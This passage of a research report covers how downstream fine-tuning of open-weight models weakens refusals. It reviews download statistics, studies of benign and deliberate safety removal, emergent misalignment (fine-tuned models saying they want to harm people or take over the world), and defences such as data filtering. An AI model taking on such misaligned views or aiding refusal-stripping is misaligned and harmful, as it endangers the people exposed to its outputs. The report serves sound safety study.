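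Much of that supply is repackaged copies, which mainly let more people run a model. In the formula for added harm, they increase the number of uses (*u*) but barely change the average harm per use (*h*). The same is true of repackaged copies of safety-stripped models.

### Concentration of downloads

According to the summer report, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. That 1.5 per cent is about 44,400 of the site's 2.96 million models.

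Suppose the number of repositories in this second group doubled overnight, and the new ones were downloaded as often as the old. If *D* is the original number of downloads, the new total is

0.992*D* + 2 × 0.008*D* = 1.008*D*

Nearly 2.9 million extra models would raise total downloads by 0.8 per cent, or less if some of their users stopped using existing ones. Adding 444 repositories as popular as the average in the top group would raise total downloads by 0.99 per cent. On average, a repository in the top group has about 8,100 times as many downloads as one outside it.

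The exact figures deserve some caution. If 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 downloads, about 426,000 had at least that many. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 such models, even though they counted each user only once a day, which should have lowered the number. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the counting methods must have differed, unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of models in between. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the less popular 55 per cent of models accounted for 2.4 per cent of downloads. Doubling the number of these models would add 2.4 per cent to total downloads, which is still small growth compared with the number of new models.

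A more extreme statistic in Hugging Face's spring report, that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, is probably a mistake. In Longpre and colleagues' study, that percentage is the share for 2,875 models, the combined top 200 from each of 265 weeks.

Growth in the number of models may be harmful, even though the most popular models on Hugging Face are mostly small tools that cannot write an email or draw a picture. One from the site's early years, which converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare them, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the site's history. Laufer and colleagues found that the most downloaded model in their data detects explicit images.

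Such tools are downloaded far more than the chat and image models that people might misuse. If, hypothetically, chat and image derivatives received 5 per cent of all downloads and half of the downloads outside the top group, the derivatives outside that group would account for 8 per cent of downloads in their own category. Doubling them would add 8 per cent to the category's downloads, whereas doubling all models outside the top group would add 0.8 per cent to total downloads. The true figure could be higher or lower. An analyst would need to repeat the calculation for chat and image derivatives alone to know how much their numbers matter.

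The less popular repositories had only 0.8 per cent of downloads, but that is more than 12 million, since one model alone had 1.55 billion. A model with 50 downloads can also do serious harm if it has a narrow purpose. For example, an image model fine-tuned to depict a particular person can do harm with only one user. Obscure models could therefore matter much more for sexual image abuse than their share of downloads suggests. For harms that need many users, such as bad advice from a popular chatbot, the 44,400 most downloaded repositories matter more than the millions of others.

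### What a download measures

Hugging Face records a download when software requests one of a model's designated files. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face chooses these files so that a large model split into many parts counts only once. The ordinary public count doesn't separate people from automated systems, so if a company's testing software fetches a model 40 times in a day, that adds 40 downloads.

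Download counts can just as easily understate use. If the hospital supplier downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to summarise 10,000 patients' notes a month, the site records one download. Lambert and Brand note that large deployments can therefore go almost unseen. But they found that download counts correlated strongly with other data on use, such as the amount of text that models process on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's data too limited to rely on, and judged their filtered download counts the best available measure.

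Those correlations are for leading original models, which have many users. They are weaker evidence that the count is reliable for a derivative with 300 downloads, because one automated system could be responsible for most of them. Downloads are therefore a rough guide to *u* for popular models but a poor one for most derivatives.

### Why repositories are not developers

One developer can publish many models. Two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, each released more than 200 on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but built no original model of that size. It is therefore a downstream developer of very large models, and it counts as one developer despite its more than 200 uploads.

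Some uploads do not represent real developers. Lambert and Brand found that a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 was mostly spam, even though they counted only models with more than five downloads. *PostTrainBench* showed that AI agents can now fine-tune small models by themselves, so one person could have an agent produce and publish dozens of variants in a week. If this becomes common, the number of models will rise faster than the number of people making them.

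The number of accounts can also be lower than the number of people modifying models. Fifty engineers at a company may share one account, and a community account may publish the work of hundreds of volunteers. Whether those volunteers count as one downstream developer or hundreds depends on what the count is for. A regulator deciding whom to hold responsible may want to count organisations, while someone forecasting how many malicious people will modify models needs to count individuals.

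Any estimate of how many developers made the 151,448 Qwen derivatives depends heavily on the number of models per developer. OpenAI's figures for its fine-tuning service imply an average of at least 20 models per organisation. An average of 20 would mean about 7,600 developers made the Qwen derivatives, while an average of two would mean about 76,000. The number could be much lower if a few automated accounts uploaded most of the models. Williams and colleagues put the total number of downstream developers "in the thousands", but one model family on one website may account for that many. Their estimate was probably too low, though these data are not enough to determine by how much.

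A better count would not be difficult to make. Each model's identifier on Hugging Face includes the name of the account that uploaded it, and Laufer and colleagues have made their dataset public. Anyone could use it to find how many accounts have published at least one fine-tuned model, how many did so for the first time each year, and how many have stopped. The count would still leave out models with no named parent.

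### Firms and individuals who modify models in private

Hugging Face reported that it had 13 million users in 2025 and that its numbers of users and models had both nearly doubled. Most users presumably download models or datasets without publishing anything, so far fewer than 13 million modify models and share them. The company also wrote that users were increasingly making derivatives instead of only using finished models, but it did not say how many.

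Large companies are joining as well. More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts on the site in the spring of 2026. A few months later, half of them were running private or open models there, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 30 to 50 per cent. A company can have an account without using it, or run a model it has never changed. The Fortune 500 also leaves out small firms like the hospital supplier, which are much more numerous and less likely to have staff who test models for safety.

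Some private activity may be visible indirectly. 龙 also reported that someone creates a new repository on Hugging Face every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day. According to 凤凰网's account of the fall report, the site added around 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or about 6,600 a day, including datasets and small applications as well as models. If both figures are right, the difference could be private repositories and quickly deleted ones, or the first figure could come from a busier period.

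The numbers are much larger under the broad definition of a downstream developer, which includes scaffolding. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. This count can include abandoned student exercises and programs that have nothing to do with foundation models, so the fivefold growth is weak evidence about scaffolding.

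Commercial fine-tuning services have the most exact information, since every job runs on the provider's computers under a customer's account. OpenAI gives its total as "thousands of organisations", but it must know the exact number. Other companies sell fine-tuning of open-weight models, including the American startup Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service offers only such models. Counting each customer once across all these services would give a useful minimum for the number of organisations that change weights.

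A platform's count of modified models leaves out those that companies keep on their own machines, which outsiders cannot count. It also misses models shared only on other websites, such as ModelScope in China, or passed directly between people. Someone who wants to misuse a model has a particular reason to avoid publishing it, so the developers missing from the count are unlikely to resemble those included.

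OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning will make trends harder to interpret, because the number of organisations that visibly fine-tune models through paid services may fall even if many of them continue in private.

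## Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning and accidental loss of safety

Most downstream developers probably mean no harm, but they can weaken a model's refusal training without noticing. Researchers test for this by giving a model harmful requests, fine-tuning it on harmless data and repeating the requests.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on public datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share of answers rated 5.

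One pass through the Alpaca dataset raised that share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. The Dolly dataset raised it to 23.9 and 12.1 per cent respectively, and a set of questions about images raised it to 18.8 per cent for Llama 2. Openly harmful training data raised it to about 90 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Refusals also weakened more when the training settings made each step change the weights more, so a careless developer can do more damage than a careful one with the same data.

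### Results on newer models

Both models are long out of date, but many newer ones lose refusals in the same way. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets and repeated each training run three times, because random choices during training affect the result. Three of the datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and a set of coding requests) contain varied instructions, and the other two contain school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The paper counts refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

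By that standard, refusal weakened in 81 of the 90 models trained on varied instructions, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics or medical questions. For example, Llama 3.1 originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to list steps, but it still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems.

The choice of original model can matter just as much. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring and repairing losses of safety, reports results from applying the same training to four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Training on a coding dataset lowered one model's average refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points and another's by 64.5.

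*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results in 235 versions of four models, fine-tuned on two carefully cleaned sets of conversations. Llama was fairly stable, Qwen became slightly safer and Gemma lost the most safety. Adapters tended to preserve or improve safety, while methods that train a hidden addition to the model's input more often reduced it. This is mildly reassuring, because about 96 per cent of the nearly 50,000 published add-ons examined in the study used the same type of adapter.

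Adapters do not guarantee that a model stays safe, however. Cao and colleagues used them for 120 of their 138 models, and Llama 3.1 complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests after adapter training. Training all of its weights on the same datasets raised the range to 54 to 84 per cent.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is that the model loses the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as it learns the new task. Cao and colleagues tested this using the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces for every word in a request. They fitted a simple formula to these numbers in the original model to separate the two kinds of request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

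At the last word of the request, the formula classified at least 97.7 per cent of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful ones, so the models still encoded the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But just before the answer begins, a formula fitted in the same way typically missed 39 per cent of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between detecting a harmful request and starting a refusal.

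This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If every new training example starts by helping, the model may learn to start that way whatever the request. However, fine-tuning on answers to mathematics problems, which also start by helping, did little damage to safety.

The difference may come from how closely the new data resembles the refusal-training data. In experiments with Gemma 2, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards lasted longer when the two datasets were less alike. A mathematics problem probably looks less like a harmful request than an everyday instruction does, but nobody seems to have shown that this explains the results of Cao and colleagues.

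### Models adapted for medicine, law, finance and customer service

The hospital supplier's training data covers one narrow task, but experiments don't consistently show that training on specialised data carries a low risk. In *SafeTune*'s tests on two Llama models, medical training lowered refusal rates by 16 and 24 points and legal training by 28 and 36.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) found much smaller losses. It fine-tuned two small models with refusal training separately on medical, legal and financial data. The share of 200 harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose in all six cases, by 0.7 to 10.3 percentage points. Medical exam questions did not push any of Cao and colleagues' 24 medical models past the 10-point threshold. The effect of medical training ranges from almost nothing to a drop of 24 percentage points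 in the refusal rate, depending on the model, the data and the test.

Training on customer-service data gave one of the worst results. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports training on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service, much as an ordinary company might. The average share of firm refusals fell from 42.6 per cent to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal information, so the hospital supplier has a second reason to remove patients' details before training.

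Specialised training can also improve safety if developers aim for it. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model trained on safety and ethics as well as medicine. Under attack, it behaved unsafely about 3 to 5 per cent less than the original model.

### Languages

A developer who tests only in English can miss a loss of safety in another language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and used them to fine-tune six small models. After training in Portuguese, one version of Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The same model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages. The smallest Qwen model became more cautious in most cases, but it also answered fewer harmless requests,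 so it may simply have become worse.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in a language that is not in the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless English, Korean and Chinese examples. An automatic checker flagged 17.9 per cent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 per cent before fine-tuning, while the English rate showed no clear change. Removing the Korean examples from training made no detectable difference.

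Native Korean speakers who didn't know which model had written each answer confirmed the rise, but put it at about 40 to 75 per cent of the checker's figure. The checker had also started flagging more answers to harmless questions, so it was probably reacting in part to the new model's style. Most of the other experiments relied on automatic checkers, and some of their figures may be too high for the same reason.

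### Published derivatives

Researchers choose the data and settings in these experiments, so audits of models that other people have published are a useful check. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal derivatives. Safety often changed a lot, but the same model could improve on one test and get worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their originals as controllers for care robots. The UltraMedical family was consistently safer than its originals, while three other medical families were less safe.

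*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited derivatives of a small Llama model. Excluding a safety-stripped model and a version from before Meta's chat training, there were six derivatives. Five scored 1 to 14 points lower on safety than Meta's chat model, and one scored 6 points higher. Average safety did not fall in a second family, based on Qwen. Han and Takahashi preferred well-documented models and deliberately included some trained on harmful data, so the sample does not represent Hugging Face as a whole, and the larger losses may not be accidental.

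The table applies the 10-point threshold to the experiments and audits with suitable figures. Each used its own safety score, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Fine-tuned models or averages compared | Safety fell by at least 10 points | Safety changed by less than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | 138 | 84 | 54 |
| *SafeTune* | 16 | 11 | 5 |
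| Paramkusham, models with refusal training | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Han and Takahashi, six Llama derivatives | 6 | 1 | 5 |

No model in the table became safer by 10 points or more. Of the 15 smaller results in the last three rows, 13 were losses, one was a gain and one was no change. Losses were clearly more common than gains in these experiments, but the rows can't be added up to estimate the proportion of all derivatives that lost safety. Training on Alpaca or Dolly produced many of the large losses, and nobody knows how many developers use similar data.

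### From refusals to injuries

A model can refuse less often on a test without causing more harm in use. Doctors who use the hospital supplier's summariser paste in patients' notes and have little reason to ask how to rob a bank. The supplier may also put a filter in front of the model or restrict it to one type of document, but these tests usually measure the model alone, so they can overstate how often a finished product would give a harmful answer. In the formula for added harm, they provide evidence about one part of *h*, the average harm per use, but none about how often people make such requests.

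Refusal tests can also miss the harm that matters most in an ordinary product. Paramkusham also gave the models questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Gemma 2's score fell by 10 to 13 per cent after medical or financial training, while one of the Llama models improved after legal or financial training. A medical chatbot that repeats misconceptions could hurt people who ask innocent questions, even if it refuses every criminal request.

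### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write computer code with security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. A control version trained on secure code did not. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow, flawed task.

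The original rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with ending the friendship, while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. The two consistent models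 were very large, with more than 200 billion weights each.

Small models can also become misaligned, though, and other data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval found severe misalignment in a version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion weights after training it on harmful data. The misalignment rate was 71 per cent when the test included images and 41 per cent with text alone. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite research in which training on insecure code had no effect on one Qwen model, but training on medical data led to a misalignment rate of about 42 per cent.

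The misbehaviour tends to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open-weight models that developed it had already learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task. Stopping early avoided the problem in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90 per cent of the new skill, and in the other two it kept 75 and 87 per cent. They could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced each training step to 3 per cent of its usual size. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

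Other remedies may only hide the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a change to the training examples that cut the rate of misaligned behaviour in another OpenAI model from about 20 to 3 per cent, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites similar evidence for three remedies that developers use in practice. These remedies reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones.

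Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of the apparent effect came from a difference in answer length, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

A well-meaning developer risks unknowingly fine-tuning a model on flawed data, such as a company's old code with many undiscovered security holes. The experiments used deliberately flawed datasets, so they don't show how often ordinary company data would have the same effect.

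### Cheap remedies

The simplest remedy for lost refusals is to add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to the training data. Qi and colleagues found that adding 250 of them to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of highly harmful answers from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent. The share was 19.7 per cent with 500 examples and 22.1 per cent with 1,000. Even the best result reversed less than half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

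Nikkumbh and colleagues needed fewer examples. They collected 47 refusals from the original model and added five copies of each to the training data. A more complicated method had cut the rise in flagged Korean answers from 12.7 points to 4.4. Adding the refusals cut it further, but also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

Adding the wrong safety examples can make a model less safe. Paramkusham added text from a popular dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. In the two models with refusal training, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by a further 13 percentage points on average, and by 45 in the worst case. Most of the added answers were helpful replies rather than refusals, so they probably taught the models to comply.

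Developers can also repair a model after training. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety adapter, tested on five model families. Fine-tuning had raised the average success rate of attacks from 32 to 40 per cent, and the adapter lowered it to 28 per cent with almost no change in the models' performance on their new tasks. In *SafeTune*'s tests, legal training lowered one model's refusal rate from 80 to 52 per cent. A patch that takes seconds to apply raised the rate to 73 per cent, and repeating the training with a safety constraint raised it to 94 per cent. At 94 per cent, the model may be refusing some reasonable questions, so it isn't necessarily better than the original.

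None of these remedies is reliable enough for a developer to skip retesting. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, three fine-tuning runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance and sometimes by as much as 26. A developer who tests the models from several runs can release the safest one.

However, a single automatic test can give the wrong answer. One of *SafeTune*'s medical models refused 80 per cent of harmful requests on one test and 22 per cent on another. Paramkusham first reported that a Llama model failed to refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests after legal training, but the checker had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, and the true figure was 10 per cent. Before releasing its summariser, the hospital supplier should therefore use more than one test, include questions about medicines and questions in every language its users speak,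 and have someone read a sample of the answers.

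## Experiments on deliberately harmful modification

A hostile downstream developer wants to remove the model's refusals, which the hospital supplier is trying to keep. They may also want to make the model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. Experiments show that anyone with the weights can remove refusals cheaply, with little loss of ability. Adding dangerous ability seems harder, and the most thorough published test found modest gains.

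### Removing refusal training

In an early experiment, researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *TamperBench*, a much broader test, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, two of which used only harmless data. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, led the international team.

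The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method. They kept the version that gave the most harmful answers while losing no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge. The limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers. Without the limit, one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

An automatic grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a few preliminary tests on larger models, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, both slightly higher than the 8-billion-weight models from the same families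 after the same modification.

Some of these scores overstate the effect of tampering. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before anyone modified it, so it had few safeguards to lose. Several of the 21 were base models, which upstream developers publish before adding chat and refusal training. The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls the 21 leading models, but none had more than 8 billion weights and all dated from 2025 or earlier. The conclusion probably holds for bigger models too, since OpenAI's researchers brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b, its own much larger open-weight model, close to zero while preserving its general ability.

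Upstream developers can try to train a finished model so that its refusals survive later changes. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. They also tested defended models that other researchers had published. The most resistant of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was 18 per cent even before the attacks, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

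One defence did much better against a weaker attack, in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. It cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and screens its customers' data, but someone who holds the weights can use as much harmful data as they like.

Claims about new defences also need independent testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after a small batch of examples. When other researchers attacked the best of these defences, several hundred steps were enough to defeat them.

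### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals lets a hostile developer use the capabilities the model already has. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured how much capability such a developer could add to gpt-oss, which the company was about to release. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

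They compared the results with three open-weight models as released (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. Most of its improvement over the released model came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had trained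 it specifically for that.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The modified model did about as well as o3 on average in these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests.

The training barely improved the model's cybersecurity skills. The researchers used 264 exercises from hacking competitions, and the model's score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. The model remained below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and the model rarely found anything useful with the browser. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving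 up on a promising approach.

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, even after hostile training. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk small.

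OpenAI was judging its own product, but it probably overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added, which counts against the company's case. This is because its researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training. The researchers also acknowledged the problem that Alaga and Chen describe, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

The result is more than a year old and applies to one model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus notes that AI models have since surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks and that their ability to find software flaws has risen abruptly. The same test on a leading open-weight model of 2026 could produce a different result. According to the Consensus, few upstream developers run such tests, and researchers still disagree about how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

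### Compute-equivalent gain

Williams and colleagues cited *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models' abilities can be improved cheaply. The paper measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score after a change, and an unchanged model would need to be trained with *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

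Suppose a model took $10 million of computing to train, and fine-tuning it to use a web browser improves its answers as much as raising the training budget to $50 million would have. The gain is 5 ($50 million divided by $10 million). If the fine-tuning cost 1 per cent of the original training, the developer paid $100,000 for an improvement that would otherwise have cost another $40 million.

Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had needed about 20 times as much training computation, so the fine-tuning helped on those questions as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The table gives their estimates for this and some other changes.

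| Change to the model | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1 per cent | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01 per cent | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
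| Picking the best of 100 attempted solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05 per cent | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | About 10 per cent | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3 per cent | Unchanged |

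Most of the gains were above 5, but Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 5 also means less than it seems to, because most of these changes help only with certain tasks, while extra training tends to make a model better at almost everything. Still, they recommended that upstream developers leave a safety margin by adding protections before a model itself becomes dangerous, in case someone improves it later.

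Nobody seems to have repeated these estimates for current models, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides related evidence. It reports that the difference between raw models and those with further training depends on the task, and that the best performance developers achieve through further training rises fairly steadily with the computation used to train the original. Hostile developers should therefore be able to produce more capable models when they start from more powerful originals.

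The estimates from 2023 probably exaggerate what a downstream developer can add today, because upstream developers now teach their models to use tools and reason step by step before releasing them. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic improvement in general ability because gpt-oss had already had extensive training of this kind. A hostile developer in 2026 starts with a much better model than in 2023 but has fewer easy improvements left to make.

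### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, would protect an open-weight model better than training it to refuse. Their software searched the data for terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged every document with at least two of them. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

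The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid a leading defence of that kind but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models, so filtering also protects against developers removing a safeguard by accident.

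Even a tenfold increase leaves the cost of reversing the safeguard small. The hostile fine-tuning used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already had suitable texts and knew how to fine-tune a model. Finding the texts and learning to fine-tune may be bigger obstacles than the money, though AI agents are making that skill less necessary.

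Filtering also fails if a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. An extra defence prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood supplied text and hostile fine-tuning together. They pointed out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model, in which case the added harm is small.

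A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information about it, as people are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises this possibility but reports no direct test in large models. It also reports that no current safeguard against giving a model knowledge through search tools survives tampering.

Later experiments have produced mixed results. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and filtered out viral proteins. This reduced the models' ability with viral proteins, especially in larger models, but fine-tuning on the missing data restored it for about $80 at most. Recovery took three to six times as much computation in the largest model, with 3 billion weights, as in one with 650 million. If that trend continues, filtering would be more durable in the largest open-weight models, where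 it matters most, but nobody has tested this in models that large.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. Using the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, they found that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or even reverse after a change that was easy to make and left its behaviour the same. This shows that resistance to one form of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to others, but the evidence is too limited to show that filtering is useless, because they ran each comparison only three times and with far fewer training steps than the original study.

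Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a more hopeful result in *DETER*. They actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout the original training as well as filtering it out. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore it as with filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion weights, and medical knowledge was a stand-in for something more dangerous. Such defences can also hinder legitimate uses. For example, the hospital supplier would have no use for a model that is hard to teach medicine.

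A filter has to remove enough to make a difference without discarding too much useful material. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the cut. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. Strict filters that remove whole documents therefore waste good data, so the paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

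Both international assessments describe these defences as unfinished. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls technical protections for open-weight models "immature". It reports that attackers can use fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples to reverse "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Filtering looks more robust, but it probably works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

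The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, ranks careful selection of training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It adds that researchers don't yet know which abilities this works for or how to do it well at scale. Because prevention may fail once weights are public, it also recommends preparing society to withstand misuse, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

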